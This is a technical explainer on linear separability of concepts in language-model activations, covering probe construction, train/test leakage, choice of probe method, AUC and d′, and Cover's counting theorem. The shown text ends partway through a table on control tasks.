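# Linear separability of concepts across the layers of language models, and its relation to subspace size

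## Activations, concept directions and concept subspaces

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. To compute these probabilities, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A simple linear classifier can often recover properties of the text from the activations, such as whether a statement is true or which language a passage is in. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. How well this works varies from layer to layer. The property may take up one dimension of the activations or several. Researchers measure both how well the classifier works and how many dimensions the property takes up, but it is not obvious how the two are related.

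### From text to activations

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each, called the token's embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as having two parts. Attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a nonlinear step, processes each token's vector separately.

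Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it on, so that if r₀ is the embedding and Δₗ is what layer l contributes, then

rₗ₊₁ = rₗ + Δₗ.

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, a vector whose length is the model width. The width ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model yields 330 activations, counting the embeddings. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

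Because layers only add to the residual stream, what one layer writes stays there until another layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. A concept can therefore become easier to read as layers add information, and harder again in later layers. The choice of token also matters. The activation on the last word of "Paris is in France" can carry information about the whole sentence, since attention heads can bring it there, while the activation on "Paris" cannot reflect any of the words after it.

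The individual entries of an activation have no special role. If we rotated the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave as before. It is therefore natural to look for directions and subspaces, which remain directions and subspaces after the rotation.

### Dividing two classes with a hyperplane

For measurement, a concept is a labelling of texts that gives each one a value from a fixed set, such as true or false, French or Spanish, or the days of the week.

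A concept with two values divides the activations of all the examples at one layer into two classes. The classes are linearly separable if there is a weight vector w and a number b such that w·h + b is positive for every activation h in one class and negative for every activation h in the other. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

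An equivalent test uses convex hulls. The convex hull of a class is the smallest convex shape that contains all its points, and two finite classes are linearly separable exactly when their hulls do not meet. If a hyperplane separates the classes, the hulls cannot share a point, because any weighted average of points with positive scores has a positive score, and likewise for negative scores. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the shortest segment between them separates the classes.

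Four points in the plane are enough to show that linear separability can fail. The corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), can be labelled yes or no in sixteen ways, and a line can produce fourteen of them. The exceptions are exclusive-or, which labels a corner yes when exactly one coordinate is 1, and its reverse. For any score f(h) = w·h + b, f(0,0) + f(1,1) equals f(0,1) + f(1,0), because both sums are w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Both exceptions would require one sum to be negative and the other positive, which is impossible because the sums are equal. Geometrically, the convex hulls of the yes and no points are the square's two diagonals, which cross in the middle.

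A third coordinate fixes the problem. Give each point the extra number xy, the product of its first two coordinates, and a plane now does what no line could:

| Point (x, y) | Exclusive-or | Third coordinate xy | Score x + y − 2xy − ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | 0 | −½ |
| (0, 1) | yes | 0 | +½ |
| (1, 0) | yes | 0 | +½ |
| (1, 1) | no | 1 | −½ |

An MLP can compute something like this product and write it into a previously unused direction of the residual stream. A concept that is not linearly separable at one layer can therefore be separable at the next. Extra dimensions help separate meaningless labellings just as much, and with thousands of dimensions and few examples, almost any labelling becomes separable.

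*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of exclusive-or in a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Experimenters trained linear probes (linear classifiers fitted to the activations of one layer) to distinguish black stones from white ones, and got 62 to 75% accuracy. When they relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, a probe at the fourth layer reached 99%. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. If the model represents ownership and turn as two separate directions, no hyperplane can separate black stones from white ones. The activations still contain the information needed to work out the colour, so a low probe score alone is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

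Strict separability is too all-or-nothing for most measurements, since one mislabelled example can break it. Researchers usually test the probe on examples held out from training instead. A common metric is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, "separability" without "strict" means this graded quantity.

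### Directions and subspaces

Truth is a yes/no concept. If changing a statement from false to true always moves its activation in the same direction, whatever the statement is about, then one vector describes the concept. This vector is called a concept direction. The rest of the space can represent the topic, the grammar and everything else.

One direction is rarely enough to separate every value of a concept that has seven, such as the day of the week. If a model placed the days along a line from Monday to Sunday, a linear probe could separate Monday or Sunday from the other six days, but not the days between them, because a threshold can cut off only the ends of a line. If the model placed the days at the corners of a regular heptagon in a plane, a straight line could separate any day from the rest. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally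 Linear*, found such a circular arrangement in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. However, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, showed that the days behave as seven separate clusters with nothing meaningful in between.

A line in the plane can separate only some groups of days. When the days lie around a circle in calendar order, a line can separate the weekend from the working days, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. It cannot separate Monday and Wednesday from Tuesday and Thursday, because the segments joining the two pairs cross, as the diagonals of the square did. If the seven points instead spanned six dimensions, the most that seven points can span, a hyperplane could separate any group of days from the rest. The same concept can therefore occupy two dimensions or six, but a linear probe can read every grouping of the days only when it occupies six.

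A concept subspace is the span of a set of directions that together carry a concept, and its size is its number of dimensions. The word "linear" causes some confusion because it is used both for concepts carried by a single direction and for concepts carried by a subspace with several dimensions. Engels and colleagues call their weekday circle linear in that it lies within a low-dimensional subspace, but non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

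Even a yes/no concept may need more than one direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from a result by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace when the data includes both kinds. The line between the average true statement and the average false one may differ between affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France" and negated ones such as "Paris is not in Spain". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 16 models, the directions for "is true" and "is false" were not exact opposites and had a joint rank of 2. This rank is weak evidence by itself, since any two vectors that are not exactly parallel have rank 2. The effective rank is better evidence because it also accounts for how evenly the two dimensions are used, and it was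 between 1.7 and 1.9, depending on the probe.

A concept's direction is distinct from the weights of the probe that reads it. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to the activation when a text mentions a cat and (1, 1) when the text is happy. These directions are not at right angles, so a probe that used the cat direction as its weights would also respond to happiness. The weights (1, −1) avoid this because they score 1 on the cat direction and 0 on the happy one, but they point 45 degrees away from the cat direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses a similar picture to separate linear representation, which concerns how a model adds a feature to its activations, from linear accessibility, which concerns whether a probe can recover that feature.

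*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a concept direction from a probe's weights by how each transforms when the coordinates change. Under an invertible matrix A, a concept direction v becomes Av, while the probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A applied to w) to give the same readings. The two are therefore different kinds of object, although both are stored as arrays of the same length. Comparing them by angle requires choosing a geometry, which the activations alone do not determine.

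### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three claims inside it:

- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ by vectors that all point the same way.
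- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept's value.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues then proved that the claims are connected for λ, the activation just before the unembedding. The model gives a word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where γ(y) is the row of the unembedding matrix for y, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If every such difference is a positive multiple of one vector, then that vector works as a probe for gender in any context. The vector to add for an intervention is generally different. They derive it from the probe vector by choosing a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles.

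They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb forms, capitals of countries and translation between languages. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. Adding the male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) later extended the definitions to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

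The proofs cover only the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear separability in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. They also object that the hypothesis, as people usually state it, already has counterexamples if it is about all concepts and can't be refuted if it is only about some. They propose fixing the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and then asking whether some linear map predicts the concept with an error below a stated tolerance. Under this definition, a plot of separability against layer number shows a separate test for each layer, and the hypothesis can hold at layer 15 and fail at layer 3.

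### Why expect linear structure at all

Transformers contain many nonlinear steps, so it is a little surprising that linear probes work. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture makes this necessary. A transformer passes on some information through purely linear channels, namely the unembedding matrix and the matrices that determine what an attention head copies. According to the paper's Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem, if a concept takes the same value in more than one context and such a channel can read it, then the part of the activation relevant to the concept lies in the same subspace in every context.

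Let W be the matrix of the channel and h(c) the activation in context c. The channel can read the concept if some fixed combination φ of its outputs, φᵀWh(c), depends only on the concept's value. With w = Wᵀφ, this combination equals w·h(c). Activations from two contexts with the same value therefore have the same projection onto w and can differ only in directions orthogonal to it. Since w depends on the concept and the model's weights, it does not change with the context. For a later component to treat "the country of the Eiffel Tower" and "France" alike, it must be able to read both along the same w.

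The theorem assumes that a linear channel can read the concept, which is much of what one might want to prove. It adds that the same linear channel cannot read the concept if the model encodes it differently in each context. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover concepts that only affect where an attention head attends, because that computation is nonlinear. It also seems not to cover concepts that only MLPs use.

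The supporting experiment used a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a regular circle, and the probe succeeded too. So a model can solve the task without linear structure when no later computation requires it, at least in a very small network.

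Other explanations involve training or other parts of the architecture. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives linear structure from the way next-word training matches log-odds. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which true and false sequences are linearly separable only if it includes layer normalisation, a step that rescales each activation. These explanations can all be partly right.

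None of them determines how large a concept's subspace should be. Saurez and colleagues give only an upper bound of K − 1 dimensions for a concept with K values. This allows up to six dimensions for the seven weekdays, but two are enough if their representations form a heptagon. Saurez and colleagues also leave open when a subspace reduces to a single direction.

Does a concept that is easier to separate occupy fewer dimensions or more, and does the answer change with depth? A probe can easily find a yes/no concept that lies along one direction in every context, which suggests that separable concepts should occupy few dimensions. But exclusive-or became separable only when it gained a dimension, and more groupings of the weekdays are linearly separable in six dimensions than in two, which suggests the opposite.

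## Choosing examples and fitting a linear probe at one layer

We need a reliable measure of separability at a single layer before we can compare separability with subspace size. To measure this, an experimenter writes examples, chooses which token's activation to read, splits the examples into training and test sets, puts the activations on a common scale, fits the probe and scores it on the test set. A mistake at any step can produce a high AUC for a concept the model hardly represents, or a low AUC for one it represents well.

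### Writing the examples

A probe uses whatever separates the two classes in its training data. If the true statements are longer than the false ones, for example, it can score well using length alone. So the two classes should differ, as far as possible, only in the concept.

Examples about simple facts can mostly be generated from a template. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote one true and one false statement about the location of each of several hundred cities. China has many large cities, so if they had chosen the false countries uniformly at random, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have used the country name to predict the label. Instead, they drew each false country as often as it appeared in the true statements.

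Likelihood is harder to remove. In the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a probe that detects likely text could be mistaken for one that detects truth. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on likely and unlikely text, the probes did well on some true/false datasets but worse than chance on others where truth and likelihood diverged. Training on statements together with their negations weakens this confound, because likelihood then predicts opposite labels in the two halves of the data.

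Abstract concepts such as ambition have no obvious template. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure called delineation. It starts with 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books, collected without a particular concept in mind. A language model imitates the structure of each passage twice, once with the concept present and once with it absent. For example, the model turned a line in which Miss Anstice wants the girls to understand something into "I aim to reach a million followers this year" for ambition and "I need the followers to see this" for its absence. The instructions rotate through settings such as sport, politics and science so that the concept isn't tied to one topic.

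The model that writes the examples does not always follow its instructions, so Abdelwahab and colleagues relabelled every example with a separately prompted classifier. They refined the prompt until the classifier was over 90% accurate on at least 360 hand-labelled examples. They then kept only the pairs whose two examples received opposite labels, because otherwise some sentence structures would occur under only one label and a probe could use the structure to predict the label. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of four concepts.

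Even so, a probe on the average of the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 87% accuracy for ambition, so word choice alone is enough to predict most of the labels. Better templates could not entirely fix this, since people express ambition in English with words like "aim" and "reach". Accuracy of 90% at a middle layer is only a small improvement on 87%, and is weak evidence that the model has computed something abstract.

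A direct way to find such giveaways is to train a classifier that never sees the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for unsafe prompts. It fits logistic regressions to weighted counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences, on the same training and test splits as the probe, and also tries the length of the prompt alone. The outcome varies a good deal between concepts:

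- **Human or AI authorship.** Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether probes could tell German texts by people from texts by AI, and cut chat messages to 25 words because the two kinds differed in length. Word frequencies alone gave an AUC of about 0.89 on these messages, against a median of about 0.83 for the probes.
- **Abilities a query calls for.** In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B labelled 94% of ordinary queries correctly and a word-count classifier 83%. On queries with deliberately misleading wording, the figures were 60% and 39%, so the probes were using more than the words, though they suffered too.
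- **System or user instructions.** Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, predicted which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. Knowing only the type of conflict, the style of the prompts and which side made which demand gave 80% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes).

The way examples are presented can also give away the answer. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) re-examined a small nonlinear network that reads a model's activations for two replies and predicts which one a person preferred. Its accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% when it always came second. Averaging the network's scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

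Two more choices affect how to interpret a probe's score. The first is whether to keep examples that the model itself gets wrong. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked the model whether each email was spam and discarded its errors, so that a probe's failure could not be due to the model misclassifying the email. The score then measures separability only among examples the model classifies correctly, which is probably higher than separability among all examples. The second choice is how many synthetic examples to add to a small dataset. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that doubling the number of positive examples this way raised AUC by 0.026 on average, but that multiplying it by ten or twenty made performance worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the generator's style.

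### Choosing the token

Each layer has one activation vector per token, but the probe takes one vector per example. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) sorts the usual ways of getting that vector into three groups: using a fixed position, such as the last token; using a position tied to the content, such as the end of a person's name; and combining many positions, such as by averaging them.

The last token is a common default because it can carry information about the whole text. *Monkey Jump* (2026) compared positions at one layer and found that probes predicted the task a text belonged to with 82–90% accuracy from the final token, and 47–57% from the thirtieth token from the end. But activations on the last word also reflect which word it is. Marks and Tegmark sometimes found that these activations clustered by country, with statements ending in "China" together whether true or false,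 so they used the activations on the full stop instead. They had also replaced activations one at a time with those from a statement of the opposite truth value, and the full stop was among the positions where this affected the model's verdict.

Averaging over tokens suits concepts that are spread through a text. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), averaging lowered AUC for truthfulness but not for the sentiment of reviews. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score was worse than using the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUC. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that averages beat the last token at most layers for texts of a few sentences. In 32-sentence stories with only two ambitious sentences, however, the running average diluted the concept too much for the probe to track it, while the probe's score on the latest token rose and fell with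 the concept.

Software can also remove the relevant text without warning. Kirin's pairs of conversations differed only in the final reply, and the tokenizer shortened long conversations by cutting off the end. After this truncation, 649 of 8,000 test pairs were identical, including any that had been identical beforehand, and an earlier version of the analysis counted them all as errors. Keeping the end of each conversation and giving ties half credit raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. A quick count of identical inputs would have exposed the problem. Yen (2026) warns in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* that an accidental second start-of-text token, another silent error, can change a probe's apparent result.

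### Splitting by source

Held-out examples are useful only if they are not near-copies of training examples. Paraphrases, the two members of a contrasting pair, and statements about the same city share content, so a random split will put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

If near-copies on both sides of the split have the same label, the probe's score is too high. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports AUCs close to 1 even in control conditions designed to contain no information. Some bit-for-bit identical activation vectors appeared on both sides of the split.

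If the near-copies have opposite labels, accuracy can fall below chance, which is easy to mistake for a finding about the model. Suppose the members of a pair have activations c + v and c − v, where c comes from the conversation they share and v, which is much smaller, comes from the concept. With enough dimensions, a probe can correctly label a positive training example by giving c a positive score. Its partner in the test set contains the same c, so the probe wrongly gives it a positive score too. Kirin's probe for single replies was right only 21.75% of the time under a random split, and in an earlier version of the paper Kirin presented this as evidence that models store preference as a comparison between replies. After the corrections, the probe was right 54.9% of the time. Yen saw the same effect in a probe for conflicts between a text and a model's memory. Its accuracy at one layer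 was 24% with a random split and 56% when both versions of each example stayed on the same side of the split.

The leak can also inflate a score when the labels are opposite. Kirin's other probe used the difference between the two replies' activations, and the dataset contained each difference twice, once with its sign reversed. If a linear probe without an intercept classifies a vector correctly, it also classifies the vector's negative correctly, so half the answers were already in the training set. The probe scored 84.5% with the leak and 61.5% in the corrected evaluation.

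The remedy is to put all rows generated from the same source in one group, and to assign each whole group to either training or test. In cross-validation, where each part of the data (a fold) serves as the test set in turn, a group must stay within one fold. Laubrock groups each human text with all the AI texts derived from it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which fills sentence templates with pairs such as "man" and "woman", groups by template context and keeps the two members of a pair together. Sometimes grouping makes little difference. It changed AUCs by at most 0.003 in five models in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), and accuracies by under two percentage points in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). But grouping takes almost no effort and the leak is hard to predict, so there is little reason to skip it.

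Grouping cannot reveal a cue that predicts the label throughout the dataset but not elsewhere. Laubrock trained probes to distinguish AI from human writing in newspaper articles. They worked well on held-out articles, but when they were applied to chat messages, the median AUC for the Gemma 3 models was about 0.37, so the features that marked AI writing in the articles tended to mark human writing in the chats. A held-out AUC measures how well a probe works on the kind of text in its dataset, and a second dataset is needed to test whether it works more widely.

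### Standardising and fitting

Some entries of an activation vary far more than others, so experimenters often standardise them by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation should be computed from the training set alone, so that the test set doesn't influence the probe. This leak is usually much milder than the one caused by splitting a pair between the training and test sets. Laubrock had standardised using the data for choosing a probe's settings as well, but not the final test data. Excluding that extra data lowered AUC by only about 0.005 on average.

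The remaining task is to choose the weights w and the threshold in the score w·h + b. Three methods are in common use.

**Logistic regression** models the probability that an activation h belongs to the positive class as

P(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

With labels y = +1 and y = −1, logistic regression picks w and b to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) over the training examples, plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. The penalty is needed because activations have thousands of dimensions, so the training examples are often strictly separable. When they are, an unpenalised fit can always improve by making w longer, and the direction of w turns towards that of the hyperplane with the widest margin between the classes. Laubrock chose λ by a second round of grouped cross-validation within the training data. The fit also has to run to completion. A reviewer of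 Kirin's draft found that three of four fits had stopped early and that their results depended on the number of processor threads.

**Difference of means** needs no optimisation. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes, then

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

**Linear discriminant analysis** (LDA) corrects this direction for the way examples vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, the average over both classes of how the entries vary together around their class mean. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-odds of the positive class are (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant. That is exactly the form logistic regression assumes, so with unlimited data and no penalty the two methods find the same direction, as Marks and Tegmark prove.

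Σ is hard to estimate from limited data because it is so large. At a width of 4,096, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more examples than dimensions. The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, giving (Σ + εI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). As ε grows from near zero, the direction of this vector moves from the LDA direction toward the difference of means.

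Low numerical precision can also ruin an LDA-type probe. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), one such probe scored near chance because it ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The classes' scores were in the thousands and differed by about 1, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers of that size are at least 8 apart. Switching to 32-bit numbers fixed the problem.

### Scoring held-out examples

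AUC needs only the scores of the test examples, without a threshold, and does not depend on how many examples each class has. A tie between a positive and a negative example counts as one half.

For Gaussian classes there is a formula. Suppose both have covariance Σ, and let δ = μ₊ − μ₋. The score of a random positive example is then Gaussian with mean w·μ₊ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The score of a random negative example has mean w·μ₋ + b and the same variance. Subtracting one from the other gives a Gaussian with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, because the variances of independent quantities add. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

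AUC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw)) = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

d′ is the distance between the class means along the probe, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. LDA's direction gives the largest possible d′, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Suppose two classes in two dimensions have covariance [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and mean difference δ = (1, 0). The difference-of-means probe uses only the first coordinate. Along that coordinate, the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so d′ = 1 and AUC = Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

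For LDA, the weights Σ⁻¹δ are proportional to (1, −0.8). The means are still 1 apart along these weights, but the variance is now 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8² = 0.36. The standard deviation falls to 0.6, so d′ = 1/0.6 = 1.67 and AUC = Φ(1.18) = 0.88.

The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so by itself it cannot tell them apart. But it shares most of its variation with the first coordinate, so subtracting it cancels much of the noise in the first. Standardising alone would not do this, because it rescales the coordinates without removing their correlation.

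The cancellation works only while the correlation lasts. If new data had a correlation of −0.8, the same LDA weights would add noise:

| Probe weights | d′ at correlation 0.8 | AUC at correlation 0.8 | AUC at correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LDA, (1, −0.8) | 1.67 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Some researchers report d′ instead of AUC. Laubrock computes it from the measured AUC as d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC), so the word-frequency AUC of 0.89 becomes a d′ of 1.73. The conversion is useful near the top of the scale, where AUC hardly changes. A d′ of 3 corresponds to an AUC of 0.983, and a d′ of 4 to 0.998. These AUCs are too close to distinguish with a small test set. With 100 examples per class, Laubrock caps d′ at 3.64, and a perfect AUC means only that the classes are at least roughly that far apart. For studies that report accuracy, accuracy equals Φ(d′/2)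 with equally sized classes and the best threshold, so the two probes in the example are 69% and 80% accurate.

Error bars need to be computed with the same groups used to split the data. Laubrock's 300 chat messages came from only 61 human originals, so the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, drew all messages from the same original together. Treating related messages as independent would generally have made the result look more precise than it was.

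### Which probe to use

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark recommended the difference of means. They argued that logistic regression, like LDA in the example above, tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from unrelated features that are not at right angles to it. The difference of means still points along the truth direction if those features are equally common in both classes. On new true/false datasets, it was about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, but less accurate in the 7-billion one. In seven of eight conditions, moving activations along it changed the models' true/false outputs more than moving them along the logistic regression direction. Marks and Tegmark switched to the covariance-corrected version for test data of the same kind as the training data.

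Later results support that distinction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted all three probes to the same activations of Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would obey the system or the user. At their best layers, difference of means reached 81% balanced accuracy, logistic regression 92% and LDA 97%. The baseline without activations was 80%, so someone who tried only difference of means would have concluded that the activations added almost nothing. The directions were also very different. The average cosine similarity was 0.02 between difference of means and LDA, and only 0.30 between logistic regression and LDA, which agree in the ideal Gaussian case.

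Difference of means gives a more stable direction than logistic regression. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated directions separately from two halves of its topics. For English text in one model, the two difference-of-means directions agreed at 0.86 and the two logistic ones at 0.52. For Yoruba, neither method was reliable (0.11 and −0.02). This comparison requires first undoing the standardisation by dividing each logistic weight by the standard deviation of the activation entry it multiplies.

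Difference of means can also perform better than logistic regression when the data changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical questions and tested them on rewritten versions. The two methods were nearly equal in most styles, but difference of means was better in all four models on text written like clinical notes, by an average of about 0.07 AUC. It does not always transfer well, however. When Yen applied a difference-of-means direction from one dataset to another, its AUC ranged from 0.19 to 0.92 across layers, varying as erratically as that of logistic regression.

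Penalised logistic regression is the safer default for measuring separability at one layer because it does not assume that the classes have equal covariance. LDA is a good choice when examples comfortably outnumber dimensions, or with a well-chosen ε when they do not. Difference of means suits very small datasets and cases where the direction itself is of interest, but a low AUC from it may only mean that the classes vary a lot along the line between their means.

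## Telling a real result from an effect of high dimension

With enough dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate randomly labelled examples. So a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that the model represents the concept. It helps to know how many examples are needed before a probe can no longer separate random labels, and which controls to use when there are fewer.

### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can produce

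There are 2ᴺ ways to give N points one of two labels each. Cover's counting theorem gives the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce in d dimensions:

C(N, d) = 2 Σ binom(N − 1, k), summing over k from 0 to d − 1,

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The points must be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Points with random coordinates almost always are.

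Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first N points. If one of its separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two separable ones. Otherwise, it extends to only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings extend in two ways. Therefore

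C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and applying it repeatedly from C(1, d) = 2 gives the sum above.

Most probes also have a threshold, so their hyperplanes need not pass through the origin. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) accounts for this by giving every point an extra coordinate equal to 1, whose weight acts as the threshold. The four corners of a square become four points in three dimensions, and C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which matches the 14 of 16 labellings that a line can produce.

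When N is no larger than d, the sum covers a whole row of Pascal's triangle and C(N, d) = 2ᴺ. In a model of width 4,096, a probe can therefore separate any labelling of 4,096 activations in general position. At N = 2d, the sum covers half a row, so half of all labellings of 8,192 activations are separable. (Adding a threshold to the probe raises these numbers to 4,097 and 8,194.) The separable fraction equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses, so it drops sharply around this point, from about 98% at 8,000 activations to about 1% at 8,400.

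Real activations are less spread out than random points. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) proved in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that if N points span only r dimensions, at most C(N, r) labellings are separable, regardless of the width of the surrounding space. If a dataset's activations spanned 200 of the 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin could produce at most half the labellings of 400 examples. Using the model width as r therefore gives only an upper bound on the number of separable labellings. But activations often vary slightly in many directions, and each of these adds a full dimension to r. A penalised probe can make little use of them because it would need large weights, so its practical capacity is probably lower than the theorem suggests.

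Cover also asked when the training points determine the class of a new point. The new point is ambiguous if some separating hyperplanes put it in one class and others put it in the other. For random labellings in many dimensions, a new point is almost always ambiguous when there are fewer than two training points per dimension. Even with three per dimension, or 12,288 examples at width 4,096, it is ambiguous for about half the separable labellings. Probes often generalise from far fewer examples because real classes tend to cluster and because training favours hyperplanes midway between them, two effects that Cover's calculation leaves out.

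### What each control rules out

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Scores the probe on new examples | Separation due only to the number of dimensions |
| Shuffled labels | Repeats the whole procedure with the labels permuted | Leaks and errors in the evaluation |
| Control task | Gives each word a random label and keeps it throughout | Memorising words |
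| Untrained model | Probes the same architecture with random weights | Separability that needs no training of the model |
| Description length | Counts the bits needed to send the labels with a probe's help | High accuracy that takes a lot of data or a complicated probe |

Testing on held-out data solves the problem that Cover's theorem raises, because a probe that has fitted random labels can still only guess the labels of new examples. Shuffling the labels then checks the evaluation itself. If a probe trained on shuffled labels beats chance on held-out examples, the evaluation has a leak.

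How well a probe should do on shuffled labels depends on the data, so its measured score is a safer baseline than the theoretical chance level. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes probes on small models that track something along a sequence, such as how deeply brackets are nested. The experimenters moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so each label kept its original position. On the bracket task, accuracy with shuffled labels stayed near 0.242, which is what guessing from position alone achieves, while the real probe reached 1.000. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, probes trained on shuffled labels reached accuracies of up to 0.19 where chance was 1/16 (about 0.06).

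Held-out data and shuffling do not rule out memorised words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, so a probe can do well on held-out data by recognising words, even though the tags are meaningless. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones:

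| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
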